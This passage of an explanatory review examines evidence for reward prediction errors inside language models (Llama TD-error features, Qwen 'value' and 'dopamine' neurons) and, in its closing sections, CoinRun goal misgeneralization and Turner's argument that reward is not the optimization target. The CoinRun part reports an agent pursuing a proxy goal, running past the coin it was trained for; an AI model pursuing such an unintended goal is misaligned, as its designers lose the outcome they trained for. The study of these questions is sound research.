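Each model's score was its negative log-likelihood, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to Llama's picks, so lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the short-sighted model 2,864. A model that predicted only that Llama would repeat itself scored 5,745, worse than guessing. Q-learning beat the short-sighted model by 1.35 per run, which means it typically made a run's picks about four times as probable as the short-sighted model did. That advantage is modest over dozens of picks, but it was consistent enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.001).

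So Llama probably takes into account where its first pick leads. The fit is weaker evidence of how it does this. In the original two-step task, uncommon transitions help to distinguish learners that adjust stored values from learners that plan. The simplified game has no uncommon transitions, and a planner that worked backward from the points in the prompt would also choose well.

### The feature in block 34

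Llama has 80 layers, called blocks, and each passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. A concept may be spread over many of these numbers, each of which may also contribute to other concepts. Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy its input using only a few active features. Its first half turned the 8,192 numbers into 16,384 features, setting any negative ones to zero, and its second half produced an approximation of the original numbers from those features. Training penalized both the error in the copy and the total activity of the features, which kept the number of active features low. The autoencoder received no information about TD errors. The researchers compared its features with TD errors afterwards.

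The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each block, using 18,000 sets of activations recorded just before Llama's picks. In some of the games, the points or the effects of the first pick changed halfway through, which should cause large TD errors. The best match was a feature in block 34, whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. The feature's activity jumped after unexpected changes, much as the TD error did.

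A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature (0.58² = 0.34). This was the highest correlation found in a search through 80 blocks. The researchers also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, partly because this matched Llama's activations well, so the correlation might be somewhat lower in new data.

Switching this feature off made Llama play worse. When the researchers multiplied its activity by −10, features in later blocks tracked values and TD errors less closely. These results are good evidence that Llama uses some information the feature carries.

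*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) sets a higher standard for showing that a model uses a particular quantity. When researchers replace the quantity with its value from a different prompt, the model's prediction should shift toward what the new value implies. Setting a feature to zero can't show such a shift. For an RPE, researchers could raise the feature after a pick and check whether Llama then favours that pick, as the rats favoured the risky lever after extra dopamine.

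Demircan and colleagues found similar correlations in two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although both played the game worse than Llama. They did not report switching off features in either model. Each autoencoder was specific to one task, so the experiments don't show whether the feature in block 34 tracks TD errors in other tasks. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* describes a search for TD errors in language models solving problems instead of playing for points.

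### Someone else's reward

In the second task, fifty Q-learning programs learned to cross a five-by-five grid, earning 1 point at the goal and losing 1 for every other step. Llama read the record of their moves and predicted the next one, rather than playing the game itself.

The model's predictions were better when the record contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Removing the rewards also made later predictions worse. Reversing their signs worsened them less than removing the rewards did, so some of the benefit may come from the rewards marking where the goal is, whatever their sign.

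The correlations were stronger in this task. The researchers chose one feature from each of four blocks, and every chosen feature had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Switching off all four made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off weakly correlated features from the same blocks had little effect.

These TD errors belonged to the Q-learning programs, which had chosen all the moves. The prompt addressed Llama as the player, with sentences such as "You get -1 points", and gave it the goal of finishing in as few steps as possible. But Llama only had to predict moves that the programs had already made, which doesn't require wanting the points. Similarly, someone reading chess commentary can tell when a player is unpleasantly surprised without caring who wins. Tracking what learners expect can help a model predict text about them, so an RPE-like feature is poor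 evidence that the model wants the reward.

Demircan and colleagues also tested a simpler way to predict the moves, a look-up model that favours whatever move the program made from the same square in its best episode so far. On the small grid, its predictions were very similar to Llama's. On a seven-by-seven grid with a random starting square in each episode, the look-up model fell to about chance, but Llama could still learn to predict the moves. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than they matched look-up values on both grids. This makes look-up an unlikely explanation for Llama's general ability, but the researchers ran the experiments in which they switched features off on the small grid, where Llama's predictions are hard to tell apart from the look-up model's.

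On a grid, a feature that appears to track value may really be tracking position. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer (the type of network used in most language models) to find a goal on a five-by-five grid after reading a record of exploration. They could decode the value of each square accurately from the network's activations, and even more accurately when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves the network could make. Further tests suggested that the network computed the direction of the goal and moved that way, without using values. Llama is much larger and may not do the same.

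### A TD error with no reward

In the third task, Llama read a sequence of nouns, such as one beginning "cake, horse, gift, horse", and predicted the next noun. The task had no points, goals or actions. The sequence came from a random walk on a network of 15 nouns in three groups of five. Two nouns in each group also had a link to another group. Each noun had four possible successors, so the best possible predictor would be right 25 percent of the time, and Llama was right 24.3 percent of the time.

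TD learning can be used on such a sequence to predict how often each noun will come up in the future, with later appearances counting for less. The full table of these predictions is the successor representation. At each step, every noun has its own TD error:

1 if this noun is the current one, otherwise 0 + discount × expected count from the next noun − expected count from the current noun

Suppose the walk is at "wall", which has three links within its own group and one to the group that contains "sock". The expected count of "sock" is 0.9 from the linked noun in that group and 0.5 from each of the other three, an average of 0.6. With a discount of 0.9, the expected count from "wall" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

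| Next noun | Probability | Surprise (nats) | TD error for "sock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one across the border | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.27 |
| Each of the three in the same group | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.09 |

All four steps are equally surprising, but crossing the border makes "sock" more likely to appear soon, while staying makes it less likely. The TD errors average zero, like those of a value learner with correct estimates. But nothing in the sequence is good or bad, so these errors are not reward prediction errors.

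Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with two learners. One learned the successor representation through TD errors. The other counted how often each noun followed every other noun, and its error was how surprising the next noun was.

| Quantity | Highest correlation with Llama's features |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Counted transitions | 0.49 |
| TD error | 0.60 |
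| Surprise | 0.18 |

They then switched off the feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error. Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 percent, and the three groups became distorted in the activations of the next block.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.18 is the best evidence that the internal error is more than surprise, but this evidence has two weaknesses. First, the surprise came from the counting learner, not from Llama's own probabilities. G. and Lindsey found that a closely related Llama model tracks its own surprise, so the 0.18 doesn't show that Llama lacks such a signal. Second, in this task the researchers smoothed the TD error by averaging it over all earlier transitions, but they don't describe doing the same for the surprise. A smooth signal that fades as the sequence becomes familiar may be easier for some feature to match.

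The comparison also covers only the nouns. The researchers did not test whether surprise explained the features from the two games equally well.

### Learning the map or copying the last step

Related experiments in 2025 and 2026 used a similar task with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. As the walks got longer, the model's activations for the words came to form the same grid. The researchers took this as a sign that the model rearranges its representations to do the task.

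*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, an induction circuit treats "bird" as a likely next word when "apple" appears again. The circuit consists of two kinds of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to the current one. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current token earlier. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word before is always a valid next step.

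Switching off 32 induction heads reduced the probability that the model gave to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word with its neighbours. When Arditi took 16 random lists of numbers and added to each the average of its neighbours' lists, a grid appeared after a single step.

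The successor representation of a noun adds up that noun, its possible successors, their successors and so on, with decreasing weights. Arditi's mixing step produces something like the first two terms of that sum, so Llama's activations for the nouns could resemble a successor representation without any TD learning. Arditi did not examine the features that match TD errors, but Demircan and colleagues themselves ask whether induction heads could produce them.

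In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue that the model both copies and infers structure. They gave it walks on a grid and on a ring. When they replaced its activations during a ring walk with those from a grid walk, its predictions moved towards steps on the grid, including some that had never occurred in the ring walk. This is weaker evidence of inference than it sounds, because the grid walk may have contained those steps, and activations from a late layer could carry over a prediction made by copying.

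A second test partly avoids this problem. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations on grid walks and ring walks, then added it to the activations during new ring walks. This moved the model's predictions about 45 percent of the way from ring to grid, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. It was much harder to produce steps the model had not seen, which suggests that copying remains important.

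### Could a forward pass do TD learning?

Nobody has traced how Llama would compute a TD error, but a transformer can do so in principle. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) studies how transformers can learn from reward without changing their weights. It proves that, with certain weights, each layer performs one round of TD updates on all the transitions in the prompt, as *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

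Suppose the prompt records a move from the start to the apple that earns no points, then a pick that earns 9. All values begin at zero. In the first layer, the error is 9 for the apple and 0 for the start, so the apple's value becomes 9. With a discount of 0.9, the start's error in the second layer is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. The value moves back one step per layer, as it moved back one step per trial when the monkeys learned about the juice. The values and errors are activations, and the weights stay the same.

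The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that Llama has them. Llama also needs a TD error less than an ordinary Q-learner does. A Q-learner discards each experience after using it to correct a stored value, but Llama's prompt still contains every episode, so the model can recalculate the values before each pick. Demircan and colleagues suggest that TD learning might still help with predicting text, because it learns what tends to happen over longer stretches.

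### Points in a prompt and reward in training

"You get 9 points" is a reward in the game, but the software running Llama processes it like any other text. The message's effect depends on where it appears.

| Where the sentence appears | What the software does with it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| In a prompt, with frozen weights | Computes activations | Later picks in the same run |
| In pretraining text | Computes the next-token loss | The weights, making the whole record more likely, including any bad picks |
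| In a game used for reinforcement learning | Takes the 9 as a reward | The weights, making picks that beat the baseline more likely |

Demircan and colleagues' experiments belong in the first row. If the feature in block 34 helps Llama learn, it does so by changing later activations. That learning is lost when the prompt is deleted. A critic's TD error, by contrast, changes the weights.

Numbers in a prompt can improve a model's answers on other tasks too. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), the model answers, receives a numerical score as text, and tries again with all its earlier answers and scores in the prompt. In one test, Qwen3-32B received scores of 1 or 10 for pieces of creative writing. Many attention heads consistently attended more to the high-scoring answers, and others to the low-scoring ones. The method outperformed asking models to revise their own work. *Reward Is Enough* calls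 this reinforcement learning, which reasonably describes the behaviour, but the scores were not a training signal, since the model's weights never changed.

It is harder to establish whether Llama had ever been trained with reward. Meta released Llama 3 70B both as a base model and as an instruction-tuned assistant, which it had trained further on example answers and human preferences. Demircan and colleagues call their model "Llama 3 70B" and describe it as pretrained, but they don't specify which version they used. Their prompts are continuous text with no chat format, which suits a base model but would also work with an assistant. Kowalyshyn and colleagues state that their model was not instruction-tuned.

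If the experiment used the base version of Llama and the feature really is an RPE, Llama is a good counterexample to the idea that a network containing an RPE must have been trained with reward. If it used the assistant version, training on people's preferences could have helped produce the feature. This doubt applies less to the noun results, because a TD error about which noun comes next is useful for predicting text whether or not the model was trained with reward.

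Neither case gives much support to the opposite inference, that training on prediction error produces an RPE. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was also trained on next-token prediction, but it could not learn the game.

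## "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in Qwen models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for a forecast of whether a language model's own answer to a problem will be correct, whereas the points in Llama's game were part of the prompt. They worked mainly with models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. They report that they can read this forecast from a small set of "value neurons" and changes in it from a set of "dopamine neurons".

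A neuron here is one number, or coordinate, in the hidden state. Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 of them in each layer.

### A probe that forecasts success

The model answered problems, and a checker gave each finished answer a score of 1 or 0. The researchers then trained a value probe, a small two-layer network that reads the hidden state from one layer of the model and outputs a single number. They trained the probe by TD learning, in the same way as a critic, with the checker's score as the only reward, and kept the language model's weights fixed.

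Next, the researchers removed inputs from the probe, starting with the coordinates it had weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with 1 percent of the coordinates as with all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, that leaves about 36 value neurons per layer.

They took most of these measurements before the model had written any of its answer. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher number to a problem the model goes on to solve than to one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. They describe the results at this early point as moderate and report an AUC mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the answer.

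In the appendix, the researchers trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems, and applied it to grade-school problems. The probe reached an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.640 from asking the model how confident it was and 0.661 from using only the length of the question. Much of what the probe detects before the answer begins could therefore be simple information about the question, such as its length.

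The small number of neurons isn't very surprising, since a forecast is a single number and one coordinate could in principle hold it, as Xu and colleagues point out. The other 99 percent may also carry the information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested a similar claim about neurons that predict when a model will make things up. The selected neurons did predict this, but they were samples from larger groups of correlated neurons, and none was universal across three sets of questions. The value neurons seem more consistent across datasets, since the sets found on each overlap far more than expected by chance. A probe trained only on the discarded coordinates would show whether the selected ones carry information that the rest lack.

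Xu and colleagues base their search on an idealized form of reinforcement learning, in which the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to the action's value minus the value of the situation. They suggest that a capable model may therefore encode value. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between these values. Two next steps worth 0.9 and 0.7 would get the same probabilities as two worth 0.4 and 0.2, so a model could choose well without representing whether the problem is going well overall.

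### Measuring a change in the odds

For the dopamine neurons, the researchers split each answer into paragraphs. At each paragraph break, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the share of correct endings as an estimate of value. Suppose three of ten endings are correct before a paragraph and eight of ten after it. The paragraph has raised the chance of success by 0.5. A second probe learns to predict this change, the TD error, from the model's activations.

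TD errors therefore enter the study in two places, and neither of them trained Qwen.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, in the earlier reinforcement learning | Scores of Qwen's answers | Scales changes to Qwen's weights |
| TD error of the value probe | Neighbouring outputs of the probe, or its last output and the checker's score | Changes the value probe's weights |
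| Change in the chance of success | Endings sampled at two paragraph breaks | Serves as the correct answer for the dopamine probe |

The researchers calculated the number in the last row from dozens of sampled endings, which the model didn't have while it was writing the original answer. If the dopamine probe predicts that number, something in the activations correlates with it, but that doesn't show that the network computed an expectation and subtracted it from anything.

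### A change or a level?

Xu and colleagues trained and tested the dopamine probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. A threshold makes sense because, with ten endings at each break, two estimates of an unchanged 50 percent chance would typically differ by about 0.2 through luck alone. But the filter also removes the paragraphs in which nothing unexpected happened. Half of the evidence that the monkeys' dopamine neurons carried an RPE was that they didn't respond when the juice arrived on schedule, and the filtered data can't contain anything comparable.

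A neuron that tracked only value could pass such a test. Suppose a problem starts with a 0.3 chance of success, and the chances after four paragraphs are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. Before the probe reads a coordinate, the researchers subtract that coordinate's average over the whole answer and divide by its spread. This neuron's average is 0.55, so the subtraction gives −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the third paragraph passes the filter, and there the neuron's reading and the TD error of 0.5 are both positive. In an answer that goes from 0.8 to 0.3, both are negative. The fourth paragraph would show that the neuron tracks value rather than TD error, because the TD error has returned to zero and the value has not, but the filter leaves it out.

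Another problem is that the averaging includes text written after the paragraph in question, so the probe's input contains information the network did not have at that point.

A sharper test would compare paragraphs that end at the same value. If one paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 and another lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, an RPE should be positive for the first and negative for the second, while a value should be the same for both.

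The probe's predictions correlate weakly with the measured changes. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.281, averaged over all layers and three training runs. It fell to 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, though some of that drop must come from noisier estimates.

### How the first version found them

The first version of the paper identified dopamine neurons without a dopamine probe. The researchers collected correct answers to problems that the value probe had given a low forecast, and wrong answers to problems it had given a high one. For each neuron, they subtracted its lowest smoothed activity in the surprising failures from its highest in the surprising successes. They ranked neurons by this difference and called the top 50 in each layer dopamine neurons.

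This score is high for any neuron whose activation swings widely. A neuron that peaked and dipped in every answer, right or wrong, would score highly, because the score does not penalize peaks in wrong answers. Finding peaks and dips in a neuron chosen this way therefore adds little evidence, but their timing could be informative.

The main example was neuron 1,517 in layer 5. In one surprising success, its activity peaked around the 300th token, when the model derived a key conclusion, then fell back and peaked again near the final answer. In a surprising failure, its activity dipped between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the model made a mistake. The fall after the first peak is expected of an RPE but not of a value, so these plots are some evidence against the simpler reading that the neuron tracks value. But they cover only one neuron and a few answers, and the researchers judged from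 the text which tokens were important.

The first version concluded from these cases that it had revealed "the existence of dopamine neurons within LLMs". The current version says the names are analogies and the neurons are coordinates picked out by a probe, not biologically characterized cell types. Readers who know only the study's vocabulary will probably think it makes the older claim.

### Zeroing the value neurons

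The largest effects come from setting value neurons to zero. Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1 percent in one layer at a time and had the model solve MATH500 problems. With no neurons zeroed, the 7-billion-parameter model got 75.2 percent right. The table gives its accuracy in percent after they zeroed different sets of neurons, all equal in number. The last column comes from the paper's first version.

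| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons from a next-token probe | Neurons from a probe trained only on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 68.2 |

The model clearly needs something in these coordinates. It is much less clear that it needs a forecast of success.

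The last column fits that interpretation poorly. A probe trained directly on the final score also learns to forecast success, yet removing the neurons it relies on most lowered performance by only 8.8 points on average, compared with 54.9 for those of the TD-trained probe. Xu and colleagues took this to mean that TD learning finds neurons more critical to reasoning, and they argue that the probe trained on the final score can rely on fixed features of the question. They may be right, but the difference could also come from some property of the neurons unrelated to forecasting.

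The next-token column covers the neurons that were most useful to a probe for predicting the next token. Removing them had practically no effect on the model, even though the model works by predicting the next token. A neuron's usefulness to a probe is evidently a poor guide to whether the model depends on it.

Size is the property to worry about most. Caples and Neuhaus describe how the coordinates of a language model's hidden state differ widely in scale, although theory suggests they should be about equally large. Removing a very large coordinate disturbs all the others, because Qwen divides the hidden state by its typical size (the root of the average square) before each main step of computation. For example, the hidden state (30, 1, −2, 1) has a typical size of about 15, so the second number enters the next computation as 0.07. If the 30 becomes zero, the typical size falls to 1.2 and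 the same number enters as 0.82, twelve times larger. A network could fail badly after such a change regardless of what the 30 represented.

Two of the researchers' other controls used established ways of finding important weights. The more damaging one, a pruning method called Wanda, lowered accuracy to 48.2 percent in layer 3 but to only 65.8 percent on average. A more direct control would zero the coordinates with the largest activations. Separating out the damage that comes from the size of the activations alone would also help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did something similar with sparse autoencoder features. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing 50 features one at a time added 5.50 nats to the loss in total. Removing only the part of each feature that lay along the activations' dominant direction added 0.28, and removing only the rest added 5.07. So the damage from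 removing a feature need not come from the dominant direction, even in this model, but only a measurement could show whether the same is true of the value neurons.

Xu and colleagues also compared reasoning with factual recall. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 40.2 points on grade-school mathematics and by 16.0 on science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another. This counts against the idea that zeroing damages all of the network's abilities equally. But zeroing harmed mathematics least in layer 2, and differences in answer length might explain part of the contrast. If the damage gave each token a 0.2 percent chance of ruining the answer, 99 percent of five-token answers would be unaffected, but only 45 percent of 400-token answers would be. A fairer comparison would use tasks that need long answers but no reasoning,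 such as copying or translating a passage.

In another experiment, the researchers used the value probe to choose a fifth of the neurons in the value neurons' layer and zeroed them. This changed the activity of neuron 1,517 much more than zeroing a random fifth did, which they take as a sign that value and dopamine neurons are connected. But zeroing 1 percent is enough to ruin the smaller model's mathematics, so zeroing 20 percent might change almost anything downstream.

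The current version of the paper is inconsistent about how strong its causal evidence is. The abstract still says that the experiments "provide causal evidence", while the body calls them "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". The open problems it lists include large activations and the possibility that probes trained on different sampled answers would select different neurons. The paper also thanks Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved the researchers' understanding of the results.

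### Value neurons before reinforcement learning

To test whether reinforcement learning put a forecast of reward into Qwen, Xu and colleagues trained value probes on the original Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that different teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. About 44 percent of the top 1 percent of neurons in the original were also in the top 1 percent of each descendant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. The two descendants shared about 38 percent of their top neurons with each other.

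The forecast was therefore readable before this training, and the training did not move it. Learning to predict human text could explain this, because such text contains wrong turns, corrections and confident conclusions, and a model that detects whether a calculation is on track will predict it better. Unusually large coordinates would probably also stay where they were during fine-tuning, so some of the overlap may reflect size again. The comparison covers only value neurons, so it doesn't show whether the original model has anything resembling the dopamine neurons.

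These experiments trained the probe on rewards, in the form of the checker's scores, regardless of how the language model itself had been trained. A researcher could train the same probe on a model that had never received a reward, and the probe would still output a forecast of reward.

### A search guided by the probe

Xu and colleagues used the dopamine probe to score reasoning steps while a model worked on a problem, so that a search program could pursue the better ones. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3 percent, against 67.3 percent for the best alternative they tried. A probe trained on competition problems also raised accuracy on grade-school problems, from 90.7 to 94.4 percent.

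These gains show that the activations contain information about which steps are good, but not that this information is a prediction error. When a search compares several continuations of the same text, they all start from the same value, so subtracting it does not change their order. A continuation that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 ranks above one that raises it to 0.5, whether the program compares the new values (0.7 and 0.5) or the increases (0.3 and 0.1).

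The model proposes steps, and a search program outside it reads the number from the probe and uses it to pick one. Without that program, the model would still have the same activations but might not use them.

### From a forecast to a motive

The value neurons in Qwen don't show that the model is motivated by reward, because a system can predict an outcome without caring about it. For example, a student can know halfway through an exam that she is going to fail and not mind. An examiner with access to her brain might read that forecast accurately, but he wouldn't learn from it what she wants.

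First, the forecast would have to influence what the model does. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues provide an example of the kind of evidence needed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They studied neurons that affect how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are, and traced the effect to the final normalization step, where these neurons scale down the logits. To test a forecast of success, researchers could lower it partway through a sound calculation and see whether the model starts checking its work or tries another approach. Setting neurons to zero is a poor test, because a model that can no longer do arithmetic will fail regardless of what the forecast was used for. Xu and colleagues name targeted steering of the value neurons as a natural next step.

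*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) draws the same distinction for a Gemma model choosing between options described as painful or pleasant. It examines separately where the model represents this information and where the information affects its choice.

A model may use a forecast without trying to raise it. A system that prefers correct answers might respond to a low forecast by writing "I'm not sure about this", but so might one that has only learned how careful people write. Evidence of a preference has to come from choices where raising the forecast conflicts with something else. Suppose someone asks Qwen to write three convincing wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz. A forecast of correctness should drop as the model writes them. If the model writes them anyway, it was not pursuing correctness, even though the forecast was tracking it.

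Another problem is that reward and correctness always went together for these Qwen models, so a prediction of one also predicts the other. Even if the models were strongly attached to correct answers, that would not be an attachment to reward.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* studies preference more directly. It looks in Gemma-3-27B for states that encode how much the model wants a task and that help drive its choice between two tasks. Its probes kept working when a system prompt changed the model's preferences, for instance by giving it a different persona. Steering with them shifted the model's choices, but only weakly. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns choices, but the weak effect shows that a probe can predict preferences well without finding a strong cause of them.

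Another experiment removed the link between reward and correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained language models in a maze made of emoji, where reaching one emoji earned a reward and reaching another brought a penalty. The emoji had no obvious good or bad associations (a ruler and a card index, for example), and the researchers repeated the experiment with the roles swapped. They compared the activations before rewarded moves with those before punished moves to get one direction for reward and one for punishment.

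The two directions were nearly opposite. Outside the maze, adding the punished direction to a model's activations made it backtrack, refuse and express uncertainty more, while adding the rewarded direction had the reverse effects. The directions also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. All of this held in models that had never been trained on the maze, including one that had only been pretrained.

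This is much better evidence of use than any yet available for the value neurons, but it doesn't show that the model desires reward. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so reward was not essential to them. In a discussion of the summary *How's it going?*, one of the researchers says he doesn't think the model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although they did not study this rigorously. The model had learned to go to the ruler using a direction that represents things going well, without coming to value rulers in general.

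An RPE also serves to change what the learner does next time, which a forecast does not. With Qwen's weights fixed, the dopamine neurons could do this only within a single answer. One could test for it by lowering their activity after the model tries, say, a substitution in an algebra problem, and counting how often it tries a substitution again later in the same answer. Xu and colleagues also propose using the probe's output to reward individual steps in further training, though they note that the probe may need retraining once the model has changed. That output would then help change Qwen's weights, but the training program would be using it, as it uses a critic's TD error.

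## A game agent rewarded for coins, and the argument that reward is not the optimization target

The Qwen models earned rewards only for correct answers, so nobody could tell from their training whether they had learned to pursue rewards, correct answers or neither. In the video game CoinRun, researchers separated two things that had always gone together in training and watched what the agent did.

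### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents trained on some levels of a game can play new ones. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so there are always more to train on.

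In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game to test what a trained agent does when the coin is moved. The coin was the only source of reward and was worth 10 points. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin beside the wall at the right end. The network had no memory and received only the screen image as input, not the reward.

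The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

The coin often lies on the way to the right, so an agent can collect it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a simple program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, which could explain the difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The coin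 may still have slightly influenced the agent's behavior, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

### Why the reward didn't decide

In every training level, an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading right would have made much the same moves and collected the same 10 points. PPO computes its updates from the actions and the rewards, so the reward did not favor either agent. The network probably learned to head right because that is easier to learn than heading for the coin, which requires finding a small object on the screen.

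When 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent became much more likely to go for it, even though ignoring the coin would have lost very little reward. If an agent that only runs right happens on a randomly placed coin about 55 percent of the time, as the simple program did, it earns an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 points per level, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

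This isn't guaranteed to work. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training with rewards between 0 and 1 that stops once the average reward is within some margin of the best possible. They prove that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than this margin, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if 2 percent of levels distinguish the goals and the margin is 0.02, training could stop with an agent that only runs right.

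Their remedy is to have a second program look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that only runs right would then face many levels with the coin behind it. They prove that if an agent comes close to minimizing this worst-case shortfall, it can't have the problem on any of the available levels, provided the reward is correct on the unusual ones. In their experiments, current methods of this type reduced the problem but didn't always eliminate it.

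Armstrong and colleagues tried a proprietary algorithm called ACE, which examined images from the new levels without any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. The earlier 200 million steps of training with reward had not settled which goal was intended. A person chose between the two functions by comparing two pictures, which provided one bit of feedback. After more training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

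### What the critic learned

The CoinRun agent had a critic, which learned to predict reward from reward prediction errors, so it was the part of the system most likely to have learned the coin's value. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So a network trained on reward prediction errors can still learn an estimate that depends on something that merely accompanied the reward.

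The actor and the critic had learned different things, even though they had trained on the same rewards and shared most of their lower layers. The researchers made it possible to walk through the end wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there.

| What the agent might be pursuing | Coin beside the end wall | Coin elsewhere | Permeable end wall |
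|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| The end wall | Runs right | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall |
| Moving right | Runs right | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall |
| Reward, which it expects at the wall | Runs right | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall |
| Observed | Runs right | Usually runs past the coin | Goes through the wall |

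The fourth row is a reason for caution. An agent that wanted reward, and had learned to expect it at the wall, would also run past a moved coin. It could not learn that reaching the wall no longer brought reward, because it had no memory and never received the reward as an input. The permeable wall is better evidence against the possibility that the agent wanted reward, since the actor walked away from the place where the critic predicted the most reward.

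Turner's definition involves a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. Neither test gave the agent that choice. Reaching the moved coin would have both completed the task and earned the reward, so the agent gave up both when it ran past the coin.

### Turner's claims

Turner's definition doesn't require an agent to represent reward explicitly. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above all else. He also argues that reward is a means of changing a network and shouldn't be read as a measure of how good an outcome is. According to a note added in 2023, the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

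A network trained on a reward that perfectly describes its designers' goal may still acquire a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the right. This can happen even if the "reward hypothesis" is true and all goals can be well thought of as maximizing a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count that hypothesis among three dogmas of modern reinforcement learning.

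### What a reward strengthens

Turner describes someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and the decision to take a bite. Reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. But if the person was already thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would strengthen that thought too. Turner accepts that people or agents can become reward optimizers this way.

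Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he withdrew this claim because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. A policy gradient makes a rewarded action more likely, which can mean weakening a computation that was active at the time but made that action less likely.

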